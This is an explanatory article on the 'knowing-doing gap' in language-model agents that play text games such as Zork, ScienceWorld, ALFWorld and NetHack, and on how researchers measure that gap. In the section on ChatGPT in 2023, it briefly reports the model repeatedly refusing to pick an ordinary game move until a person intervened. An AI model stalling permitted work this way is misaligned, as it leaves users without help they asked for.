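# The knowing-doing gap of prompted language model agents in interactive text environments

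## What are interactive text environments, and what is a knowing-doing gap?

An interactive text environment is a simulated world presented entirely in text. The program describes a place and the things in it, the player types a short command, and the program works out what changes and describes the result. Text adventure games such as *Zork* are the best-known examples, and researchers have since built others around school science and household chores. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can play in these worlds because they can read the descriptions and write commands. They often play badly, sometimes in odd ways. For example, a model whose character keeps dying from rotten food will, if asked, correctly explain that rotten food can kill. Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for a model's failure to take an action that it correctly identifies as the right one when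 asked separately. "Knowing" here means only that the model answers a question correctly, which leaves open whether it understands the answer.

### The loop of play

The genre goes back to *Colossal Cave Adventure*, which Will Crowther created in 1975 and Don Woods expanded in 1977, according to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022). The player types commands as free text, and a part of the program called the parser interprets them and accepts or rejects them. For example, suppose a game opens in a stone kitchen with a lamp on the table, a closed cupboard, and stairs leading down.

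| Step | Command | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open cupboard | Inside the cupboard is a brass key. | 0 |
| 2 | grab the shiny thing | I don't know the word "shiny". | 0 |
| 3 | take key | Taken. | 5 |
| 4 | go down | It is pitch dark. You can't see a thing. | 5 |
| 5 | take lamp | There is no lamp here. | 5 |

One command and one reply make a step, and one continuous attempt at the game makes an episode. The parser didn't recognize a word at step 2. It understood the command at step 5, but the lamp was still upstairs. The score is a poor guide to what happens at individual steps. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) points out that a change in score often rewards a long series of moves, and that some games give a score only at the end or not at all.

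*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) describes a text game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. At each moment the world is in some state *s*, which includes where the player stands, what the player carries and what is in every cupboard. When the player issues a command *a*, the transition function T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that the next state is *s′*, and the reward function R(*s*, *a*) gives the points earned. The player sees only an observation *o*, which is the text on the screen, and any points; *s*, T and R stay hidden. Different states can therefore produce the same text. A dark cellar looks the same whether the lamp is on the kitchen table or at the bottom of a well, and only a player who remembers the earlier steps can tell which. Navigation is also difficult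 because exits in these games need not obey ordinary geometry, and the player has to work out whether a move succeeded and whether the room at the other end is new.

Finding a usable command is hard too. A vocabulary of 700 words yields about 240 billion four-word strings. On Hausknecht and colleagues' illustrative figures, the parser might accept 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in the current situation. People cope by using common sense. They know, for example, that a locked chest needs a key, and that finding a key later is a reason to go back. In 2019 Hausknecht and colleagues wrote that artificial agents had no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it. Language models can now explain at length what to do with a locked chest, so missing common sense is no longer enough to explain failure in these games. This raises the question of how a player can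 have the knowledge and not use it.

### Three kinds of environment

The oldest kind consists of adventure games written for people to play. In Infocom's *Zork I*, the player leaves a white house to search for treasure in an underground world, and needs a light source to survive there. Researchers mostly access such games through Jericho, the software that Hausknecht and colleagues released with their paper. It connects a game to a learning program, reports the score, and can save and restore a position. It can also list the commands that would have an effect by trying each candidate, checking whether the game's internal tree of objects has changed, and then restoring the saved position. The collection mixes Infocom titles with later amateur games, and ranges from *9:05*, which follows an office worker through an ordinary morning, to *Anchorhead*, a Lovecraftian horror story. *TextQuests*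 (2025), a benchmark for language models, uses the same software to run 25 Infocom games, including all three parts of *Zork*.

By 2022, language models could correctly answer more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in school science tests. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built *ScienceWorld* to test whether the models were merely retrieving the answers. It simulates 10 connected locations and up to 200 types of object, with simplified rules for heat, electric circuits, chemical mixtures, plant growth and inheritance. Its 30 tasks come from the elementary-school curriculum. In one, the player must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The player gets the fork from the kitchen, carries it to a workshop, wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb, looks at the bulb, and puts the fork into a blue box if the bulb lights or a green box if it does not.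 Each wire needs its own command, which must specify the terminal. Many tasks have several solutions (ice melts on a stove, over a campfire or on the counter), and the score rises as the player completes subgoals. Objects can also change without a command from the player. For example, a plant dies if it gets no water, and an object can burn to ash if it gets too hot.

In *ALFWorld* (2020), Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues made a text version of ALFRED, an existing visual simulator of a robot in a house, so that an agent could practise in text before dealing with images. There are six types of household task: putting an object somewhere; doing the same with two objects; cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere; and examining an object under a lamp. The sample episode in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) opens with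 a list of the furniture in a room and the instruction to put a pillow in an armchair. The commands are coarse, so a single "heat" stands for a whole series of movements at the microwave. But the text describes only the effect of the last command and where the agent is, and the pillow may be in any of a dozen places. When a command fails, the reply is "Nothing happens", whatever the reason. The agent can hold only one object at a time, and trying to pick up a second gets the same reply.

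*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines all three kinds in one test suite, so they can be compared directly. A walkthrough is a list of commands that completes a game.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the suite | 12 | 30 | 54 |
| Average walkthrough (steps) | 5.83 | 41.67 | 87.15 |
| Points along the way | no | yes | yes |
| Error messages that give a reason | no | yes | yes |
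| Dead states | no | yes | yes |

A dead state is a situation from which the player can no longer complete the task, such as after losing an object that the task requires. Jericho's games vary widely around their average length, from 17 steps to more than 500. These lengths are best read as lower bounds, because a player who has never seen the room has to search for the pillow, whereas a walkthrough goes straight to it. The lengths also indicate how much history a player has to keep in mind, about 6 steps in one case and 87 in another. For this reason, *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classes all three environments as adventure games. It describes the central difficulty of the genre as maintaining a coherent record of locations, items and unmet conditions.

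### Prompted agents and trained agents

A prompted agent is a language model that plays from instructions and the history in its context (the text it receives as input), without any training on the environment. Cui and colleagues told each model that it was playing a text-based game, that it should aim for the highest score, that it should answer with a single short phrase, and that it could try "help" when stuck. At each step, the model received a new description and produced a command, and both stayed in its context for the next step. They stopped every episode after 100 steps, 13 more than the walkthrough of an average Jericho game takes. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave more help in *BALROG*, a benchmark of six games. Their models received the rules, a list of permitted actions with a short description of each, and the last 16 observations. Evaluators disagree about how much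 the instructions should reveal, and Cui and colleagues regard such help as expert knowledge that the agent should discover for itself.

Earlier agents learned a game by playing it or by copying an expert. The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network, one of the agents that Hausknecht and colleagues tested, receives a list of valid commands at every step and estimates the total reward that would follow each one. It improves these estimates over many episodes of the same game on which the researchers then score it. BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues built for ALFWorld, learned from an expert's demonstrations on a training set of 3,553 tasks. Agents like these can play competently without being able to answer questions about the game. The network, for example, only produces a number for each command, so researchers cannot ask it why a lamp is useful. Researchers can question a prompted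 agent about the game as well as watch it play, and they need to compare the two results to find a knowing-doing gap.

### Three levels of knowing

To say that a model "knows what to do" can mean that it knows a general fact, a general procedure, or the right next step in the current situation. In the conductivity task, the fact is that metals conduct electricity. The procedure is to wire the object into a circuit with a battery and a bulb and watch the bulb. The right next step might be to connect the fork to the red bulb, if the orange wire is already connected to the battery and the fork is in hand.

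Facts and procedures hold for any workshop, and a model can learn them from textbooks as part of its parametric knowledge, meaning what it retained from training. The right next step depends on the current situation, such as where this particular fork is now, so it can't be learned from a textbook. Taking that step requires state tracking, which is keeping a correct record of where one is, what one holds and what has changed. It also requires wording the action in a way the parser accepts. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between declarative knowledge, which one can state, and procedural knowledge, which one shows by carrying something out. Their distinction is not the same as the first, because a model that recites the procedure for testing a fork has shown declarative knowledge about a procedure. It would have to carry out the test, including wiring the circuit, to show procedural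 knowledge.

The cellar in the invented game shows why the levels matter. One player types "take lamp" in the dark, knowing the fact (lamps give light) and the procedure (carry a lamp into dark places) but mistaken about where the lamp is. If asked for the best next command, this player might well have answered "take lamp". The answer would match the action, so the failure is in state tracking. Another player has a knowing-doing gap, and answers that one should go back up and fetch the lamp but types "take lamp" anyway. The two players look the same in the transcript, so researchers need a separate measurement to tell them apart.

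### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase became known through *The knowing-doing gap* (Pfeffer and Sutton, 2000), a business book about why companies fail to do what they know they should do. The two Stanford professors spent four years comparing more and less successful firms, and came to think that the gap between knowing and doing in companies is larger than the gap between ignorance and knowledge. Stanford News Service's *Smart talk, too little action plagues firms, researchers say* reported when the book appeared in October 1999 that business people often agreed on what good practice was and admitted that they did not follow it. Pfeffer and Sutton blame fear, competition inside the firm, over-complicated measurement, mindless reliance on precedent, and talk that replaces action. Most of these causes depend on a workplace, so later writers adopted the name and the pattern but little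 of the explanation.

In November 2024 Paglieri and colleagues applied the phrase to language models that play games. Their main case was *NetHack*, a notoriously hard dungeon game. Models often left the dungeon shortly after the start, which ends the game at once, yet they correctly identified this consequence when the researchers asked about it in a separate conversation. They also ate rotten food despite knowing the consequence when asked. A month later Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *LMAct*, found the same pattern in chess, where models with detailed expert knowledge of the game lost most of their matches to a deliberately weakened chess program. They connected it to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 described "know-how" as more than knowledge one can put into words.

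Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) credit both papers and measure the gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average payouts. In 87 per cent of its written reasoning, a model with 27 billion parameters correctly worked out which button a standard algorithm would favour, but it still tended to press the best of the buttons it had already tried. Their smallest model mostly repeated whichever action filled its history, however low the payout, which recalls Pfeffer and Sutton's complaint about precedent.

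These founding cases involve different levels of knowledge. In *NetHack* the models knew a general fact, though one that nearly settles what to do, since there is hardly ever a good reason to leave the dungeon in the opening moves. Chess knowledge is mostly fact and procedure, and a player can know the principles of the endgame without knowing which move to make now. Only the bandit task tests whether the model knows the right next step at the moment it chooses, and that task has no rooms, objects or parser.

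Later papers still use the term in different ways. *PaperGuide* (2026), which studies a small model that reads scientific papers, treats the gap as a quantity to reduce and measures it with a version of the bandit task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the gap as a model's ability to write down the correct algorithm for a problem combined with its inability to execute it correctly. This definition also covers a model that loses its place halfway through. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for long business simulations, separates failures of state estimation, where the agent has the wrong picture of the situation, from failures of control, where the picture is right but the action does not follow from it. It counts only failures of control as a knowing-doing gap, and argues that earlier evidence cannot show how much of an agent's poor performance they account for.

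## How can a failure to use knowledge be told from a lack of it?

To find a knowing-doing gap, researchers need two measurements of the same decision. They stop the game at some point and ask the model which action is right, giving it the same history that it has as a player. Separately, they let it play on from that point, with neither the question nor its answer in its context. The gap is the probability that the model does not take the correct action, given that it named that action when asked:

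gap = P(does not take the correct action | names the correct action)

### Why subtracting two scores does not work

Suppose researchers stop a model's games at 200 decision points. The model names the correct action at 160 of them and takes it at 110 of those 160. At the other 50, it names the correct action but takes a different one, so the gap between knowing and doing is 50/160, or 31 per cent. Suppose also that the model takes the correct action at 20 of the 40 points where it named a wrong one.

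| | Took the correct action | Did not take it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the correct action | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| Did not name it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The totals alone, a quiz score of 80 per cent and an action score of 65 per cent, differ by 15 percentage points. That difference is (50 − 20)/200, because the 20 correct actions that the model took without naming them offset 20 of the 50 that it named but did not take. The difference would be 5 percentage points if the model had acted correctly at all 40 decision points where it named a wrong action, and 25 if it had done so at none of them. The gap would be 31 per cent in each case, because the model would still have failed to take 50 of the 160 correct actions it named. Real comparisons are usually cruder. A game score does not count correct actions, since one mistake can prevent a player from scoring any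 later points, and a quiz seldom covers the exact situations that came up in the game.

The table also shows that 50 of the 70 wrong actions, or 71 per cent, followed a correct answer. This share can rise while the gap shrinks. A model that named the correct action at all 200 points but took a wrong action at two of them would have a gap of 1 per cent, yet all of its wrong actions would follow a correct answer.

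*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models recognize that a task needs an external tool and whether they then call one. It reports the share of items where a model recognized the need but did not call a tool, minus the share where it called a tool without recognizing the need. On tasks that always require a tool, this difference was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of a large Qwen3 model and 1.96 points for the version trained to write out its reasoning first. The larger figure is strong evidence of a gap, since the model must have recognized the need but failed to call a tool on at least 42.58 per cent of the items. The smaller figure is harder to interpret, because both kinds of mismatch may have become rare or they may have nearly cancelled out.

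### A model that works out the rule and breaks it

Schmied and colleagues come closer to measuring the gap itself. In their bandit task, they told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down a standard rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), to compute each button's value under the rule, and then to choose accordingly. In the version that the model wrote down, a button's value is

average payout + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

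where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is large for a button that the player has rarely tried and infinite for one that the player has never tried. The rule therefore makes the player try every button before settling on a favourite.

The model played 64 games of 50 steps each. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if its calculation ranked the same button highest as the true calculation did, even if it made arithmetic slips. By this standard, its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time (an appendix gives 89 per cent). They then called an action "optimal" if it followed the rule, "greedy" if the model pressed the highest-valued button among those it had already tried, and "other" if it did neither. They report that 58 per cent of actions were greedy and 21 per cent optimal, but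 leave it unclear whether these are shares of the steps with correct reasoning or of all steps. On either reading, the model broke the rule in about three quarters of the steps where its reasoning was correct. The exact figure is 79 per cent on the first reading, where another 21 per cent of actions were "other", and 76 per cent (66/87) on the second, where 8 per cent were "other".

Not all of this is clearly a knowing-doing gap. In the one example the paper prints, the model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It correctly gave the other buttons an infinite value, but then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it. It also wrote that the untried buttons had high priority but that green's value was high enough "to warrant another try". The model's action matched its conclusion, and both were wrong. This would not count as a knowing-doing gap under the definition above,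 because the model never named the correct button. Schmied and colleagues did not separately ask the model which button was right, and they do not report how many of the failures resemble this one. Their figure measures how often a model fails to act on correct intermediate results, which is a broader kind of failure.

They also trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning that led to high payouts. Both models' payouts then came closer to those of the best possible play. The 2-billion-parameter model tried more of the buttons. When its history contained few repetitions of one button, it chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent. It also improved at tic-tac-toe, where its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75 on a scale from −1 (always losing)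 to 1 (always winning).

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train, and do not report the same measurement for the models they trained. Better play after training is only indirect evidence of a narrower gap, since it could also come from trying more buttons. The largest model came close to the UCB rule's results without training once the researchers made it try every button at the start of each game. This suggests that its main difficulty was exploring, and that it could choose well among buttons it had tried.

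*PaperGuide* measures the gap before and after training on a three-button version of the task. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model acted on its correct reasoning in 41.6 per cent of cases and the trained one in 50.3 per cent, so the gap fell from about 58 to 50 per cent. This is modest, given that random presses would hit the right button a third of the time. The reasoning was also correct at only 13.7 per cent of steps before training and 16.5 per cent after it, so the comparison covers a small share of the steps, and that share changed with training.

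### A quiz on *NetHack*

To follow up their *NetHack* cases, Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about the game, including one about rotten food and one about the stairs out of the first level. They graded whether each answer was accurate, whether the model concluded that players should avoid the behaviour in question, and whether it avoided that behaviour in its own games. Some situations never came up in a model's games, which leaves 24 pairs of a conclusion and a behaviour to compare. The counts below treat partly correct grades as correct.

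| Behaviour to avoid | Right conclusion | Of these, made the mistake | Wrong conclusion | Of these, made the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Overeating | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Leaving by the first-level stairs | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Making a monster invisible | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Praying to an angered god | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Total | 17 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Models that drew the right conclusion still made the mistake in 9 of 17 cases. Most of these cases involve rotten food, which is the quiz's best evidence for a knowing-doing gap because all seven models concluded that they should avoid it and five ate it anyway. The evidence about the stairs is weaker than the usual summary suggests, because four of the seven models did not conclude that players should avoid leaving. All four left, as one would expect from ignorance. On overeating, every model that drew the right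 conclusion acted on it.

These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. Each behaviour also has a single grade for all of a model's games, so a model that ate rotten food once and refused it ten times would be hard to tell from one that always ate it. The questions also make the danger explicit, but a player has to notice that the food is rotten. A model that failed to notice would have known the general fact but not the right next step.

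### Asking and acting at the same point

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) is the largest study to test a model's knowledge and its choice of action at the same point. It used 19,663 frozen situations from ALFWorld, two other simulated worlds, customer service, web browsing, tool use and programming. In each situation, the model answered factual questions, such as what it was carrying and whether its last action had succeeded, and separately chose the next action from a list. Most of the systems were fast models that pick from a list in a single pass and write no text. The study also included GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, for comparison.

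For the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85 per cent of wrong actions came when the model had answered every factual question correctly. This is a share of errors, like the 71 per cent in the invented example. It sounds more alarming than the conditional rate, which is how often these systems chose a wrong action when they had all the facts right. That rate was 10 to 21 per cent. Of the six, GPT-6.1 had the highest share and the lowest conditional rate.

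Even that rate is not yet a knowing-doing gap, because knowing the facts does not always settle what to do. Suppose the questions cover only where the player is and what the player is holding. Two situations may have the same answers while the pillow is on the sofa in one and in a cupboard in the other, and the right next action differs. Li and colleagues turn this into a test that requires no model. They group the situations *S* that share the same correct answers, and write *G*(*s*) for the set of correct actions in situation *s*. The questions are sufficient only if

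⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *s* in *S*,

which means that at least one action is correct in every situation of the group. If no such action exists, a model could answer every question correctly and still have no way of knowing what to do.

To meet this condition, Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations with an explicit procedure, in which the model had to apply the first of four rules whose condition held. A fast commercial model called JEV answered questions about the rules' conditions almost perfectly and always chose correctly when it received only the facts. When it had to choose from the full history, it was right 79 per cent of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the history raised this to 97 per cent. This is strong evidence that a model can have all the knowledge it needs and still fail to combine it into a correct choice. Other models failed less often. Gemma 4 31B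 chose correctly from the full history 99 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.1 did so 93 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors came from a lack of knowledge.

In 644 ALFWorld situations, Li and colleagues also asked models for the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or going to an appliance. JEV chose a wrong action in 183 of them. In 41 per cent of these errors it answered the factual questions correctly but gave the wrong sub-goal, and in another 37 per cent it got both right. An evaluator using only factual questions would have attributed both groups to a failure to use knowledge, but more than half of those errors involved not knowing what to do next. However, GPT-6.1 gave the correct sub-goal only 35 per cent of the time, while choosing the right action in 95 per cent of the situations. A model can evidently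 act well without dividing the task up as the evaluators do, so a wrong answer does not prove a lack of knowledge either.

### What else can look like a gap

The correct action sometimes depends on information that the player never received. If opening a door kills the player without warning, a model that opens it lacked the relevant knowledge. The same problem arises when evaluators compare an agent with a reference player that can see hidden facts, because the agent may do worse both from missing those facts and from failing to act on what it knew. *STOCKTAKE* mostly avoids this problem by giving its reference player the same weekly reports as the agent, although the reference player also has the true probabilities behind the simulation. Li and colleagues likewise work out the correct actions only from what the history reveals.

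*STOCKTAKE* also shows the danger of judging an action by its result, because a stock shortage is not a reliable sign that a model ignored its own diagnosis. In its simulations of long port delays, the four models ran out of stock in 34 to 43 per cent of the difficult weeks that they had correctly diagnosed. Some of these shortages may have been unavoidable, because the weeks bad enough for a model to notice were also the hardest to manage. The two models with the worst overall scores ran out least often in the weeks they had diagnosed, and, judging by their records, they probably overspent on protection.

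An answer key can also be too strict. Li and colleagues replayed the choices that had been marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had all the facts right. In ALFWorld, 34 per cent of these choices were as good as the listed answer, and in *TextWorld*, a family of generated text games, 96 per cent were. Some of the remaining mismatch may be inconsistency. When the researchers repeated the test five days later, JEV made the same choice in only 96.3 per cent of situations, so a gap of a few points may not mean much unless evaluators know how often a model's choices change between runs.

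The parser can also prevent a good decision from taking effect. In the games that Paglieri and colleagues ran, the software replaced an invalid command with a default action, such as doing nothing or moving north. A model that chose the right action but worded it badly would appear to have chosen something else. The Gemini models received a score of zero on *TextWorld* because Google's interface blocked many of the prompts as unsafe, so that score doesn't measure their knowledge or their play. Letting a model choose from a list of actions removes the wording problem, but it also makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to work out what is possible. In tic-tac-toe, the model that Schmied and colleagues trained scored 0.75 with a list of legal moves and 0.45 without one.

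A model that searches sensibly but slowly can also reach a step cap without having made any particular wrong move. Paglieri and colleagues stopped *TextWorld* games after 80 steps, although even a perfect player would have needed more than 20 for some of them. A cap can even change which strategy is best. With 20 buttons and 50 steps, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than the UCB rule itself, which uses its first 20 presses to try each button once.

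Many quizzes test knowledge at the wrong level, asking for a general fact when the game requires the right next step. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives several reasons why such questions are easier. They are short, leave out distracting details and earlier events, and often offer a few ready-made actions with the consequences spelled out. A later section covers the separate test of whether supplying the relevant facts during play improves performance.

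Finally, the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, in a grid world described in text. They cut its reasoning off at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median decision, the forced choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text announced a choice, the forced choice had nearly always settled before the announcement, typically about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. Much of the later reasoning may therefore have been explanation after the fact. The text still had an influence, though. When Okcu and colleagues inserted the opening of the reasoning from another decision, the forced choice tended to follow it.

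This matters most for studies that infer what a model knows from the reasoning it writes while acting, as Schmied and colleagues, *PaperGuide* and *STOCKTAKE* all do. A correct sentence in that reasoning shows that the model could produce it, but not that the action depended on it. Okcu and colleagues also questioned their model separately. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and chose that direction anyway. These cases avoid most of the problems above because the model could see the whole grid and had only four moves to choose from. But the researchers present them as illustrations, so they show that the gap can occur but don't measure how often.

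## How well do language models play Zork and similar adventure games?

Language models play *Zork I* better than they did in 2023, but without a guide they still earn only a small part of its 350 points. The game awards points mainly for finding 20 treasures and putting them in a trophy case. A score alone cannot show a knowing-doing gap, so the most informative tests are those in which researchers also asked the models questions about the game.

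### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) first asked ChatGPT about *Zork I*. It could describe the game roughly but could not explain correctly how to complete it. It gave the goal as collecting treasures and solving puzzles to defeat an evil wizard. The treasures and puzzles are right, but *Zork I* has no evil wizard to defeat. When they asked for a walkthrough, ChatGPT invented parts of it. In its walkthrough, the player opens the mailbox outside the house and finds a leaflet, then returns, opens the mailbox again and finds a brass lantern. The lantern is actually in the living room.

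A person then relayed messages between ChatGPT and the game. At each step, ChatGPT received the game's description and a list of valid actions from Jericho, and had to choose one. The list helped a lot because it left few choices. In the opening scene, for example, ChatGPT could only open the mailbox or walk in one of three directions. Tsai and colleagues supplied the lists because ChatGPT often refused to suggest an action without one. When it suggested several actions, they used the first.

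| Player | Points (out of 350) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 |
| ChatGPT, reminded of its past actions | 15 |
| ChatGPT with human guidance | 35 |
| ChatGPT with human guidance and reminders | 40 |
| NAIL | 10.3 |
| Three agents trained on *Zork I* | 32.6 to 38.8 |

NAIL is a program that plays text games using general rules that its developers wrote by hand. It had not been trained on *Zork* or on any text about it, yet it did as well as ChatGPT alone. The trained agents, by contrast, had played the game thousands of times. Reminders of the current score, the number of moves so far and the last action raised ChatGPT's score by 5 points, but this may have been luck, since the paper links to only one transcript for each version of the test.

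The paper bases its claim that ChatGPT was competitive with existing systems on the scores of 35 and 40. Tsai and colleagues print an example of the "human guidance" involved. The player climbs from the kitchen into a pitch-dark room, and ChatGPT sensibly goes back down. It then refuses several times to choose anything from the kitchen's list of actions, at one point complaining that "down" is missing. The person tells it that the list contains directions other than "up", and later repeats the list and asks which directions are in it. These replies got the game moving again, but they also steered ChatGPT away from the dark room, and one of the other directions, west, leads to the lantern. The higher scores are therefore partly due to the person's help.

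### Questions about the map and the goal

Tsai and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could learn the game's layout by reading the first 70 steps of a correct walkthrough, which they gave it one step at a time. For some questions, ChatGPT had to say where the player would end up after one or two moves from a given place. For others, it had to say which moves led from one given place to another. Half of the design covered paths that the walkthrough had followed, and the other half covered those paths in reverse.

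| Question | Correct on paths in the walkthrough (%) | Correct on reversed paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Where does one move lead? | 75.0 | 29.1 |
| Where do two moves lead? | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Which single move leads there? | 65.6 | 45.0 |
| Which two moves lead there? | 38.7 | 3.8 |

Overall, ChatGPT answered 42.5 per cent of the first kind correctly and 39.4 per cent of the second. Tsai and colleagues conclude that it was relying on superficial memory of the text and had not learned a world model, an internal picture of the places and how they connect. Their main evidence is the difference between the two columns, since someone with a map can read it in both directions.

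The reversed paths are weaker evidence than they look, because passages in *Zork* do not always reverse. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* mentions a one-way trap door. If a walkthrough goes from one room to another and never comes back, a careful reader can guess the way back but cannot be sure. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 109 questions about which moves to make, in which case the 3.8 per cent would be one correct answer out of 26.

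The left-hand column is better evidence because ChatGPT's context contained everything it needed to answer those questions, yet it got at least half of the two-move questions wrong. If a player cannot say how to get from the cellar to the gallery, it lacks knowledge of the current situation, even though that information is in its context, so its failure to go there is not a knowing-doing gap.

In a third test, Tsai and colleagues fed ChatGPT the walkthrough again and asked at each of the 70 steps what the next goal should be. They judged only 17 of the answers good. The good answers included finding a way into the boarded-up white house after the player had walked around part of it, and the bad ones included climbing back up a cliff that the player had just climbed down.

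Many of the other answers named an action instead of a goal. In the living room, ChatGPT proposed to examine the sword and perhaps get the lantern, but Tsai and colleagues wanted the goal behind these actions, to explore the house and inspect as many objects as possible. Their standard seems harsh, because the player will need the lantern underground and "what is the next goal you want to achieve?" is a vague question. Li and colleagues later found with GPT-6.1 in ALFWorld that a model can choose the right action nearly every time while seldom naming the sub-goal the evaluators wanted. So 17 out of 70 is better evidence of how ChatGPT described its plans than of how well it could plan.

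In the 2023 tests, ChatGPT could state the aim of *Zork* but little else that would help a player achieve it. The tests do not establish a knowing-doing gap in the game, because nobody separately asked ChatGPT for the right action at the points where it chose a wrong one.

### Fifty-four games, a hundred steps each

Tsai and colleagues studied one model and one game. Cui and colleagues tested 34 models on 54 Jericho games for *TALES*, with a cap of 100 steps and no lists of valid actions. They repeated nearly every test five times and found little variation.

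No model did well on these games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average among models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, at 9.5 per cent of the available points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average among reasoning models, at 13.4 per cent, but Cui and colleagues had run it only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had completed all its runs, averaged 12.5 per cent. The same models did far better in environments that researchers built for testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, got every point in *TextWorld*, whose games ask the player to collect ingredients and follow a recipe.

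The 100-step cap partly explains the low scores. A player who followed Jericho's walkthroughs would have only 57 per cent of the points after 100 steps, and 13.4 per cent is nearly a quarter of that. But for at least 19 of the games, the walkthrough reaches the full score within 100 steps. An agent that finished those 19 and scored nothing on the rest would average 35 per cent, so the models must have failed at many of the short games too.

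Sparse scoring also hides progress. In four of the 19 short games, including *Moonlit*, the walkthrough earns no points in its first 50 steps. An agent could play half of such a game perfectly and score the same as one that never left the first room.

The cap matters more in *Zork I*. Following the walkthrough earns 29.1 per cent of the points, or about 102, in the first 100 steps and reaches the maximum between 300 and 400 steps. The best agents scored less than half of that 100-step total, or fewer than about 51 points. This is still well above the 15 points that ChatGPT scored in 2023 with reminders and a list of valid actions, so models had improved at the game, though the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

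Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that the models had seen *Zork* before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the game by name many times in its written reasoning, and they infer from this that it and other models were trained on transcripts of people playing. They say the model therefore has the walkthrough implicitly, in its parameters, and conclude that such knowledge does not make up for poor reasoning.

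If they are right, the model would know the solution to the whole game and fail to use it, a striking example of the knowing-doing gap. However, recognizing a game is much easier than remembering its solution. In 2023, ChatGPT recognized *Zork* and then put the lantern in the mailbox. A model that read a walkthrough in training may remember only small parts of it, in which case it plays poorly because it lacks knowledge. To find out, researchers would have to stop a game at various points and ask the model for the next command in the walkthrough, which Cui and colleagues did not do.

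Some behaviour in their transcripts is hard to explain by missing facts. Some agents did not work out that they needed a light source in the dark, where a monster called a grue eats the player. Others kept trying to open a door after they had found another way to the room behind it. Current models could surely explain that a lamp is useful in a dark cellar, so the first case may be a knowing-doing gap, though the agents may instead have failed to notice the dark or to remember where the lamp was.

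Microsoft's public leaderboard for the suite has since grown to 40 entries. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, leads on the Jericho games with an average of 16.1 per cent at its highest level of reasoning effort, compared with 15.7 per cent at the medium level and 14.2 per cent at the low level. Longer reasoning before each command therefore added only about two points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with written reasoning (12.5 per cent) than without it (13.0 per cent). The leaderboard lists no models from 2026.

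### Longer games and newer models

Most models play *Zork* poorly even with more than the 100 steps allowed in *TALES*. In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) gave models 500 turns. A good player can finish the game in 228 moves, but most of the models collected only a couple of treasures and found fewer than half of the rooms. Aiken tried giving the models a complete map, letting them draw their own, and giving them no map tool. They all explored about equally well when they drew their own maps, but their results varied widely when they had the complete map. One DeepSeek model mostly made up the game's replies instead of reading them, so it never really played.

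Scores on *Zork I* are also low in other tests. *Playing With AI* (Aiken, 2026), which gave some models instructions from the game's original manual, reports an average of around 50 points. Models could give up if they judged that they were permanently stuck, which may have ended some games that a more persistent player could have continued. In the 500-step runs of *TextQuests*, GPT-5 averaged 37.8 per cent without hints. This percentage is not comparable to the share of points in *TALES*, because *TextQuests* measures progress by checkpoints at essential puzzles and milestones.

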